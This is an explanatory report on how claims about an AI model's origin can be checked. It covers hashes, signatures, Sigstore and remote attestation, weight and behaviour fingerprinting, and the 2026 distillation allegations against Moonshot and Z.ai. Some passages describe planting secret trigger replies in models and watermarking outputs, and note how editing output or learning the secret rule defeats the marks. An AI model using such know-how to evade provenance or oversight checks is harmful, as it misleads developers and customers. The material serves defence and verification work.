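# Passive Observation and Cryptographic Attestation in Claims About AI Model Provenance

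## What separates noticing a marker, verifying it and originating a signed record?

An AI model's provenance, or origin, covers who produced its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behavior), what data the developer trained it on, and which model earned the scores reported under its name. A provenance claim is a statement about any of these. Developers make them when they release a model, buyers and researchers make them about other people's models, and regulators have begun to ask for them.

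Outsiders can rarely settle such a claim by observing the model. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that the provider could serve a cheaper version than the one the customer paid for, and that the drop in quality may be hard to spot by hand. Having the weights is of limited help, because they contain no readable list of the data that shaped them.

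Suppose a model appears online with the notice "these weights are from developer D, were trained without dataset X, and scored 80% on benchmark B". Real notices look much like this one, which contains three different kinds of claim. The first is about a file. The second is about a training process that is now over, and it is a claim that something did not happen. The third is about a measurement that somebody made on some model, presumably the one posted.

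*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes much the same split. It distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this digest), provenance claims (this process, with these inputs, produced it) and property claims (it has this property, for example a test score). This use of "provenance" is narrower than the one above. Every claim in CoSAI's scheme ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

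### Noticing, verifying, originating

A marker is any visible sign that people take to indicate origin. Examples include D's name in a file's metadata, a turn of phrase typical of D's models, a statistical pattern in the weights, or a string of digits printed on a web page.

Noticing means observing a marker without testing whether it could be absent, copied or accidental. Anyone who can see the marker can do this, but it rules out almost nothing. Suppose a model is asked who made it and names developer D. A model from D might well give that answer, but so might one trained on the outputs of D's models, one instructed to answer that way, or one that picked up the habit from web pages about D's chatbot. How strongly the answer supports D as the maker depends on how often D's models give it and how often other models do, and someone who has only noticed the marker knows neither rate. If 90%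 of D's models and 1% of all others named D, hearing the name would multiply the odds that D made the model by 90.

Verifying means running a defined check whose chance of wrongly passing is known or bounded. Anyone with the inputs can run it, whether those are a file, a public key or just access to the model. A pass rules out only the alternatives that the check covers, up to that chance of error. The check need not involve cryptography. For example, if a researcher puts the same question to 200 unrelated models and none of them names D, then models of that sort name D less than about 1.5% of the time, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply if someone plants the name on purpose, since a planted name passes every time.

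Originating means creating a signed record at the time of an event, with a key that others lack. Only a party that was present and held the key can do this, usually D but sometimes an auditor or a piece of hardware. The record rules out later alteration and authorship by anyone without the key, but it does not establish that its content is true. A user who finds the weights a year after release can verify D's record, but if D made no record of the training run, the user cannot now make one.

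### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short digest of a file. In practice, the hash changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. An unrelated file has about one chance in 10^77 of giving the same result. A sound hash function also makes it infeasible to deliberately construct a second file with the same hash.

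A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can change the data later unnoticed. It needs two properties, which Balan and colleagues define informally. Hiding means the value reveals nothing about the data, and binding means its maker cannot open it to different data. A bare hash is binding but not always hiding. If D publishes the hash of its list of training datasets, an outsider who guesses the list can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. The usual remedy is to mix in a long random string r and publish C = H(r, m), where H is the hash function and m the data. D keeps r and m private until it opens the commitment to, say, a regulator, who recomputes C.

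A large model consists of many files, and a training set of many more. A hash tree covers them all with one value. D hashes each piece, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single root hash is left. Any change to any piece changes the root. To prove that a piece is included under a published root, D provides the piece and one neighbouring hash per level. For about a million pieces, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. D can use a plain hash tree to prove that a piece is in the collection, but not that one is missing, so it is poorly suited to a claim like "without dataset X".

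CoSAI recommends a flatter arrangement for releases, in which a manifest lists the hash of each file (weights, configuration and so on), with an optional root hash as a short identifier for the whole release. A user who needs only some of the files can then check only those.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The usual security goal is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages should still find it infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new one. But the mathematics connects a signature only to a key. The connection from the key to developer D has to come from D's website, from a certificate in which an authority signs the statement that the key belongs to D, or from a copy of the key that the user already holds. If an impostor gets a user to accept the wrong key under D's name,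 the impostor's signatures will pass every later check.

### One file, step by step

Now let the invented notice carry a hash, and let the weights sit on a download site.

A user who reads the hash on the page has noticed a marker. Anyone can print sixty-four technical-looking characters, and the user has not yet compared them with anything.

The user then downloads the file, runs the hash function on it and gets the same 64 characters. This step is verification, and it rules out a damaged download or a file that someone swapped on a mirror site. It does not rule out an attacker who controls the page, because that attacker can replace both the file and the hash. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days* that, for ordinary software packages, a matching hash shows that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not whether they were ever the right bytes.

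Next the user checks D's signature over the manifest. In CoSAI's procedure, the user first decides whether to accept the signer's identity, then validates the signature, then recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares it with the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches. This stops an attacker who controls the page but lacks D's private key, though not one who has got inside D's release process. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a milder case of this problem, in which a software registry signs whatever it receives, so a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

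The remaining step is the one the user cannot perform. At some earlier moment D hashed the files, assembled the manifest and signed it with the private key. The user's checks recover what D put into the record at that moment, and repeating them adds nothing to it. (The tools that developers use for this come up later, under model signing.)

### Who attests, who checks and who relies

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a computation, made by a person, an organisation or hardware. The usual vocabulary for the parties involved comes from RFC 9334, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It describes an architecture, not a protocol, for remote attestation, the procedure by which one machine shows another what state it is in. RFC 9334 is not a formal standard, although people often cite it as the standard for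 remote attestation.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates three main roles. The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to the result and decides what to do. The verifier also relies on two other parties. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester's equipment can measure and sign reliably, and a reference value provider states which values the verifier should expect.

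Evidence can reach a verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and gets back a result that it can show to anyone. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, who passes it on to a verifier. If D has an auditor examine its model once and then shows customers the report, D is using the passport model, and each customer should ask how old the report is and who the auditor was. A customer who sends D's evidence to an auditor of its own choosing is using the background-check model.

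A worked case comes from Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which proposes a design for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot write to them. Applicants want to know that the agency used the model and rubric it declared. Bicakci puts the model inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that can sign a report of the software it runs. Whoever checks the report asks three things:

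1. Does the signature trace back to the chip's manufacturer?
2. Does the measurement, the hash of what the enclave loaded, match an approved reference value?
3. Does the report contain the nonce, a fresh random number that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old report?

In RFC 9334's terms, the enclave is the attester, the chip maker the endorser, the auditor the verifier, and the applicant or appeals board the relying party.

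Birkholz and colleagues write that claims in layered attestation are normally "not self-asserted". When a device starts up, each layer of software measures the next one before launching it, and the manufacturer vouches for the bottom layer. D's release notice has no such structure. If D signs it, D is vouching for D's own conduct. An enclave's report and a signed notice are both attestations in the ordinary sense, but only the enclave's report relies on something other than its subject to support the claim. RFC 9334 also distinguishes trust, which is a choice the relying party makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system that may or may not justify that choice.

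### Authentic is not the same as true

A valid signature shows that a key holder signed these bytes. If D's model scored 62% and D signs a notice giving the score as 80%, the signature still verifies.

CoSAI accepts this openly. Its scheme follows what it calls the claimant model, in which a consumer decides whose claims to believe, checks that the claims really came from that party, and trusts the party less if a claim turns out to be false. The signature makes D accountable, because D cannot quietly edit the notice afterwards and can disown it only by saying that someone stole the key. This accountability is useful, but it deters false claims only if somebody can discover that they are false. A sceptic who has the weights and the benchmark can rerun the test and compare the result with D's signed number, but has no comparably quick way to check a claim that the model was trained without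 dataset X.

The signature leaves something unproven in each part of the notice. D can sign weights that it copied from another company, so its signature shows that D vouches for the weights, not that D trained them. D can also sign a list of training datasets that leaves one out, because a signature makes later changes to the list detectable but cannot show that the list is complete. CoSAI overstates the case for the score when it writes that consumers can "be assured" of a model's test performance if the attestation includes it. The attestation assures them only that the producer stated the score. Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI says more carefully that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

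Hardware attestation closes part of the gap, since D is no longer the only source for what ran. Bicakci is explicit that the attested record shows which model and rubric processed which input, but not that the resulting evaluation is fair or scientifically correct, so a bad rubric can still produce a valid attestation if it is applied faithfully.

### When the signer made the record

A record that D makes during an event is stronger than one it makes afterwards. The simplest reason, given by CoSAI, is that an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication. A claim signed at the end of training covers that risk, while the same claim signed at publication does not. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and considers a further signature at publication worthwhile.

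A log signed late can also be falsified with hindsight. If D signs a training log a year later, after a lawsuit over dataset X has begun, D already knows which entry matters. If D had instead published a commitment to its list of data files every day during training, it would have had to falsify the list consistently as it went, before knowing what anyone would ask. Daily commitments only make this deception harder, and a developer who planned it from the start could still do it.

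A signature alone does not prove when it was made, because the signer can write any date into the statement. But if the statement contains a nonce that a checker generated on Monday, D signed it no earlier than Monday, and if an independent public log received the statement's hash on Friday, the statement existed by Friday. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values inside a signed claim may be much older than the signature, as when a device stores its start-up measurements until it next has a network connection. They add that many enclaves have no trustworthy clock of their own.

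An outdated file can also mislead, because its signature stays valid even after its maker has fixed a serious flaw in a newer version. *Minisign 2 is here* (Denis, 2026) explains that this is why Minisign, a small file-signing tool, lets the signer bind a timestamp or version number to the signature.

Time also wears on the cryptography itself, and late 2026 brought a sharp reminder. In ONCD, NSA and CISA's *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, three US government offices announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, while seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They added that the findings do not touch the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. (Post-quantum algorithms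 are ones that cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.)

Neither statement names an algorithm, nor does NIST's short statement of 3 December, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list of algorithms the NSA wants operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Ed25519, the scheme Minisign has relied on, uses such a curve. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) draws a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the NSA already recommended the alternatives that are not on it. Denis, writing on 4 December, knew of no proof of a practical attack on Ed25519 when implemented and used correctly.

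Whoever turns out to be right, the chance that a forged signature passes is tiny only while a mathematical problem stays hard. If forging becomes practical for some algorithm, a forger can produce both new and backdated records, so an old signature that surfaces only then has little evidential value. A record that an independent party logged before the break keeps most of its value.

The obvious response is to move to newer schemes, though Valsorda notes that post-quantum signatures are much less widely available than post-quantum key exchange. Newer schemes can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though the attack affected no production systems.

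### What observation offers

Noticing a marker has one large advantage over most attestation in that it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Attestation usually requires the developer to hold a key, run the tools and be willing to sign. A developer with something to hide can decline, or sign only the flattering parts, and as long as many honest developers sign nothing either, a missing signature is weak evidence. A company that suspects a rival of copying its weights, or a researcher with only chat access, has to start from what is visible.

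Observation also still works after changes that stop a hash from matching. If someone fine-tunes D's weights (trains them a little further) or quantizes them (stores the numbers at lower precision), the new file has a different hash and D's signature no longer applies to it, although almost everything in the file came from D. C2PA, the standard for labelling photographs and other media, has the same problem. Balan and colleagues explain that it allows both "hard bindings", which are hashes and fail after any alteration, and "soft bindings", such as invisible watermarks, which can still identify an image after editing.

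Showing that a signed record is false also takes evidence from outside the record. If D signs a lie, checking D's signature won't reveal it, but rerunning a benchmark might, as might finding a pattern in the weights that shouldn't be there. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no working system that cryptographically proved the whole chain from training data to the answer a user receives, so outside evidence may be all there is for some links.

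## What can an outsider infer about a model's origin from its behaviour or weights?

In 2026 two Chinese models, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM 5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. Such an answer could result from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without using its weights. But it doesn't prove distillation, because a model can also pick up a name from web text or an instruction, as the example of developer D showed. Here the web text would be conversations with Claude that people post online. The instruction could come from a system prompt, which is hidden text that precedes the user's first message. For example, people run other companies' models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Because the tool was written for Claude, its system prompt may identify the model as Claude.

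The answer could also be the result of routing, where the service passes the question to Claude and displays the reply. The answer would then be true of the served model, the one that responded, but would give the user no information about Kimi or GLM.

Anyone who can run the weights on their own machine, with no system prompt, can rule out both routing and a hidden instruction. This is difficult with K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Distinguishing distillation from training on web text is harder, because both put the same words into the training data. Some cases fall between the two, such as a developer buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The absence of the name "Claude" from a model's output is also weak evidence of its origin, since a developer can delete the name from the training data.

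### The Moonshot dispute

The accusations against Moonshot predate K3. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese companies had run over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Reuters (2026) reports that in April the US State Department ordered a worldwide effort to draw attention to such practices.

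Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and talk of distillation began immediately. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied on 21 July that the model was distilled. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang credited the model's gains to new architecture and to a training method that gets more out of the same data. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

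The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) also quotes a claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Kratsios released nothing that an outsider could check. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers said so publicly, and that some added that a model's outputs are not under copyright.

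Shen also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. But Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 launched. Even a 15-day gap would not rule out distillation, because a developer can add another model's outputs in the last stage of training, after the long and expensive part is over.

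CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises the Chinese government's response, which flatly rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. In September, OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, recorded a further accusation by US security agencies against Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

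Two days later, Anthropic made a much more specific allegation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It alleged that over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and that customers saw Claude's answers believing they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. It puts Moonshot's total from May to July at over 23 million exchanges.

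Anthropic's account does not confirm Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used Fable to build K3. Anthropic says that most of the forwarded requests went to Opus, a different Claude model, and it never mentions K3 when discussing Moonshot. It names Zhipu as the company that targeted Fable, and says Zhipu then gave up on Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. So its public denial, from July, addresses distillation, and it has neither denied nor explained the forwarding of requests. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

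The case against Z.ai looks similar. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges to the company across 17 days in June and July. It says Z.ai passed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up before training GLM models on it. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an anonymous person familiar with the matter says that better safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. This hints that Z.ai relied on other models' outputs, since the safeguards wouldn't delay a company that didn't use them. But the claim comes from one unnamed person and concerns a model that Z.ai hasn't released, and it doesn't explain why GLM 5.2 gave the name Claude.

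### Account logs and the model itself

Nearly all of this evidence comes from providers' account logs rather than the models. The logs can show which accounts sent which requests and when, but Anthropic relies on metadata and signs of irregular activity to connect those accounts to Moonshot. It has published totals, dates and case descriptions but not the logs, so an outsider has verified nothing and has to take the word of a direct competitor with an interest in the outcome. The allegation could still be true, and it is detailed enough for Moonshot to contradict fairly easily.

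Even perfect logs would show only what left Anthropic's servers, not what another company did with it in training. If each of the 23 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 46 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of a training set of 20 trillion tokens, a size Huang used to illustrate Moonshot's training method. Huang could therefore be right that architecture explains most of K3's gains even if Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude. But a small share can matter a lot, since the last stage of training always uses little data compared with the rest. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

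Evidence in the model has the opposite strengths. Anyone with access can examine it and repeat the check, but it carries no names or dates. Researchers call a pattern of this kind a model fingerprint: something in a model's weights or behaviour from which they judge whether it is related to another model. (Whether a particular text was in the training data is a different question, for membership inference, which comes later.)

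### Comparing weights

The most direct evidence is in the weights, if those of both models can be inspected. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes GhostSpec, a method for inferring a model's ancestry from spectral signatures.

Most language models are transformers. Each attention layer in a transformer contains four matrices of weights, W_q, W_k, W_v and W_o, which control what the model draws from earlier words. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The list of these values is the matrix's spectrum. Fine-tuning mostly alters the weak directions and leaves the strong ones, which come from the original training, nearly unchanged.

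Comparing the four matrices one by one would be fragile, because someone could double every number in W_q and halve every number in W_k without changing what the model does. GhostSpec therefore uses the products

M_qk = W_q W_kᵀ and M_vo = W_v W_o,

in which such changes cancel out. For each layer it takes the largest singular values of both products, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between the two models. If one model has more layers than the other, an alignment step finds the best pairing. The average distance d then becomes a similarity score,

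score = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−k(d − τ))),

where τ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the score falls around it. Close relatives score near 1 and strangers near 0, with 0.5 at the threshold.

Wang and colleagues built a test set of 55 pairs of models around two base models, Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B, and also ran several rival methods on it. These are some of the similarity scores against Llama-2-7b. The first four columns of scores are for models that descend from it.

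| Method | What it compares | Fine-tuned (Vicuna) | Weights reordered | 70% pruned, retrained | Merged | Unrelated (Qwen2.5-7B) | Unrelated (OPT-6.7b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostSpec-mse | spectra, layer by layer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GhostSpec-corr | trend of spectra across layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| PCS | raw weights | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
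| REEF | internal activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Logits | output probabilities | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| QueRE | answers to probing questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

GhostSpec recognises models after fine-tuning, merging (averaging the weights of several models) and heavy pruning (deleting weights). Comparing raw weights sometimes fails in these cases. The two output-based methods each give a near-perfect score to a model unrelated to Llama-2. REEF does well in the table but has trouble distinguishing Mistral-7B's descendants from unrelated models. True descendants score between 0.85 and 0.89, while Yi-1.5-6B, which is unrelated, scores 0.83.

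Quantization should have little effect on a spectral method. By Weyl's inequality, adding an error matrix E to a matrix changes no singular value by more than the largest singular value of E. Moderate rounding produces a small E, so the large singular values should barely change.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. The unrelated OPT-6.7b scores almost exactly at GhostSpec-mse's midpoint. Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by the maximum F1 score, which combines missed relatives and false matches at the threshold that works best on these same 55 pairs. Accuracy on new models will therefore probably be somewhat lower. The test set is also small. Even if all 55 pairs had been unrelated and none had raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 unrelated pairs without an error.

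None of this helps with the accusation against K3. A distilled model does not inherit its teacher's weights, so there is no reason for the two models' spectra to match. Outsiders also don't have Fable's weights to compare.

### Comparing behaviour

If a model is closed, an outsider can compare only its answers with another model's. The simplest method is to give both models the same prompts and measure how often they continue with the same word, or how close their answers are in meaning. A more refined method compares decision regions, the sets of inputs to which a model gives the same answer. Two models with separate origins may agree on nearly every ordinary question but switch from "yes" to "no" at different points, so inputs near a boundary are the most informative. A fine-tuned copy tends to keep most of its parent's boundaries.

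Distillation makes it harder to infer a model's origin from its behaviour, because it trains one model to answer like another. If model B behaves much like model A, B may contain A's weights, B may have learned from A's outputs, or both may have learned from the same third source. Behaviour does have one advantage over weights in a case like Moonshot's, because it can carry a trace of distillation.

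### Marks that the owner plants

An owner can plant an identifying pattern in its model by training it to give a particular odd reply to a secret prompt, then later try that prompt on a suspect model. Jiashu Xu and colleagues did this with 11 language models in 2024, and the planted replies survived a light form of fine-tuning.

The chance of a false match is unusually easy to calculate here. Suppose the owner picks ten secret prompts and draws the reply to each at random from a list of 1,000 words. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each reply, it will match five or more about once in four trillion tries. But this holds only if the owner fixed the prompts and replies beforehand. An accuser who can choose them afterwards will look for questions that the suspect model answers oddly. The owner can rule this out by publishing a commitment before the dispute, like those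 described earlier.

Owners can also mark the text that a model produces. In a 2023 scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose tokens from the "green" part. If that part is half of the vocabulary, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations higher, which happens by chance in about one in 90,000 ordinary texts.

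Marked text can leave a trace in models that learn from it, so marking is one of the few techniques aimed specifically at distillation. Tom Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could detect fine-tuning on marked text with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. The technique works only if the owner was already marking its outputs when the training text was generated. Wang and colleagues add that editing the output, or learning the secret rule behind the marks, can defeat them.

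### Is the API serving the advertised model?

Anthropic alleged that Kimi's customers were getting Claude. Anyone who pays for a model through an API (the interface through which programs send it requests) may likewise be getting a different model from the one advertised. If the advertised model has open weights, the customer can run a trusted copy, collect answers from both the copy and the API, and test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution.

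If the genuine model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no prompt 70% of the time and the substitute 60%, the customer would need about 350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Longer answers carry more information, and pooling many prompts helps a lot. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this sort that compares whole strings of text. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. They tried it on 31 commercial endpoints offering Llama models, and 11 served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published.

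A difference between a provider's outputs and those of a trusted copy does not necessarily mean fraud. The provider may have quantized the model to save money, or wrapped the customer's prompt in an unusual template. When the advertised model is closed, the customer has no trusted copy and can only compare this month's answers with last month's, which can show that something changed but not which model is running.

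Selective substitution is harder to catch. If a service diverts 1% of requests at random, a tester who sends 100 has a 63% chance of hitting at least one diverted request, and would still have to recognise it among 99 genuine ones. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek was choosier than this. In its account, DeepSeek looked for users who came in through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed the requests of some of them to Claude. Someone testing through a plain connection would have found nothing wrong. (Zero-knowledge proofs, which a later section covers, attack the problem from the provider's side.)

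### What a positive result is worth

Suppose somebody screens 1,000 models, 10 of which derive from a given parent. The test catches 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 9.5 of the 10 derived models and about 9.9 of the 990 unrelated ones. So only about half of the flags (9.5 out of 19.4, or 49%) will be correct, despite the test's low error rates.

The result depends heavily on how likely it was, before the test, that the model was derived. If other evidence had already put that probability at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 99%. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct when there was good reason to suspect the model than when it turns up in a search of a whole repository, even if the software is identical. The assumed false-positive rate of 1% is also generous, because GhostSpec's 55 pairs are too few to establish a rate that low.

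The number of possible parents matters too. If someone compares one model with 50 unrelated candidates, at a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, tackle this problem. They return a set of likely ancestors, where most methods name a single best match, and they control the chance that the set misses one. The procedure runs as follows:

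1. Put N prompts to the target model and to every candidate, and record how far each candidate's response is from the target's.
2. For each candidate, work out how much closer to the target it is than the average candidate, relative to the noise. Take the closest one.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates at random, prompt by prompt, and find the closest again. Repeat this 1,000 times to learn how close the closest candidate gets by luck.
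4. If luck does as well in no more than a fraction α of the shuffles (5%, say), move the closest candidate into the ancestor set and go back to step 2 with the rest. Otherwise stop.

In the limit of many prompts, the set contains every true ancestor on the list with probability at least 1 − α. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, with sizes from 135 million to 3 billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates and α at 5%, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it included an average of at most about 0.2 unrelated models.

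But the guarantee covers missed ancestors, not models wrongly identified as ancestors. The shuffling step tests whether all remaining candidates are equally far from the target, and unrelated models seldom are, since one may have seen similar training data. Given enough prompts, the procedure can detect that difference and wrongly identify an unrelated model as an ancestor. The guarantee also doesn't cover a parent missing from the candidate list, and in the tests with true ancestors, all of them were on the list. Qiu and colleagues describe tools of this kind as usually a preliminary screen before more intensive checks, which is the right use given the arithmetic above.

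### Related, but how?

A true match between two models does not prove that one was derived from the other, because both may descend from a third. GhostSpec also cannot show which model came first, because its distance from A to B is the same as its distance from B to A. Evidence of direction has to come from another source, ideally a dated record that an independent party holds.

A match also does not show whether the use was permitted. Many developers publish weights so that others will build on them, and Wang and colleagues note that most who do build on them comply with the licence. Showing that a suspect model descends from model A does not establish who created A, so a claimant needs separate evidence that A is their own work.

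Some ownership claims are false. Jian Liu and colleagues showed in 2024, mainly with image classifiers, that several published schemes for settling ownership let a dishonest accuser prepare evidence that would later match independent models. A scheme that is robust against model theft may therefore still allow false accusations. The remedy is to make accusers commit to their evidence early and to test it on models known to be independent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an accused developer could use their method to show that its model is no closer to the accuser's than other models are.

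### Several signals together

Defenders of fingerprinting can reasonably reply to much of this that nobody has to rely on one test. In the screening example, if a model also failed a second test with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first, the probability would rise from 49% to about 99%.

That calculation assumes the tests are independent, and it is easy to overestimate how independent they are. Two tests that use the same weights may give a false positive because of the same coincidence. If the second test also flags half of the unrelated models that the first test wrongly flags, a model flagged by both has only a 65% chance of being a true match. A match in the weights, an unusual shared error and a dated download record together are much stronger evidence than three versions of the same similarity score.

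In 2024, a small team released Llama3-V as its own work, but critics pointed out that its code and structure closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model. Llama3-V could also read an ancient script on bamboo slips, which MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to do using unpublished data, and it made the same mistakes as their model. Coincidence could perhaps explain the similar code, but it is unlikely to explain the shared ability and mistakes as well. Members of the Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

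The evidence against Moonshot has not reached that point. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own logs, which are some evidence, but both companies are rivals of Moonshot and outsiders cannot inspect either set. The case still lacks a signal from K3 itself, such as a mark planted in Claude's outputs that appears in K3's answers, or records from Moonshot's side showing where its customers' requests went.

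## What does a signature on a model or dataset establish?

The Moonshot case lacks records that the developer made before anyone had a reason to argue about them. Signing is the easiest way to create such records, and it takes a developer very little effort. A signature on a model establishes that whoever controlled a particular key or account vouched for exactly these files. If the signature was recorded in a public log, the log also establishes roughly when this happened. Many people expect the word "signed" to mean more than this.

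### Signing and checking a model

The main tool is a model-signing library from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Google announced the library's first stable version in 2025, together with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. The specification behind it is called OMS, and OpenSSF (2025) also credits contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

The library works with ordinary long-lived keys, but Google recommends Sigstore, a signing service that spares developers from guarding a key for years. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how the two fit together:

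1. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model's folder. It splits large files into pieces of 1 GB and hashes each piece.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. The computer makes a fresh pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that login. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
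4. The computer signs the manifest with the private key, which it never needs again.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and gets back a proof that the log contains the entry.
6. The publisher uploads a small file holding all of this next to the model.

A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. With Sigstore, the user's software also checks that the certificate names the expected login and that the log entry was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The log entry's date matters because the certificate has nearly always expired by the time anyone downloads the model.

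Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a large model. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B (30 GB) in 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B (2.3 TB) took 32 minutes, including less than a second for signing and logging. Downloading the larger model over a one-gigabit connection would take about five hours, so checking it would add relatively little time.

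Rekor is a transparency log, a public hash tree whose operator can add entries but can't remove any without detection. The design follows Certificate Transparency, which engineers created after attackers broke into DigiNotar, a website certificate issuer, in 2011. If a thief signs a model in a developer's name, a developer who checks the log can find the entry, but the log can't prevent the signing.

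A dishonest publisher could sign two different versions of "release 1.0", log both, and send one to a chosen victim, whose check would pass. Both entries would stay in the log as evidence, but somebody would have to compare them. Google therefore slightly overstates the protection when it writes that logging makes "split-view" attacks impossible, so that every user gets the same model.

### Who signs

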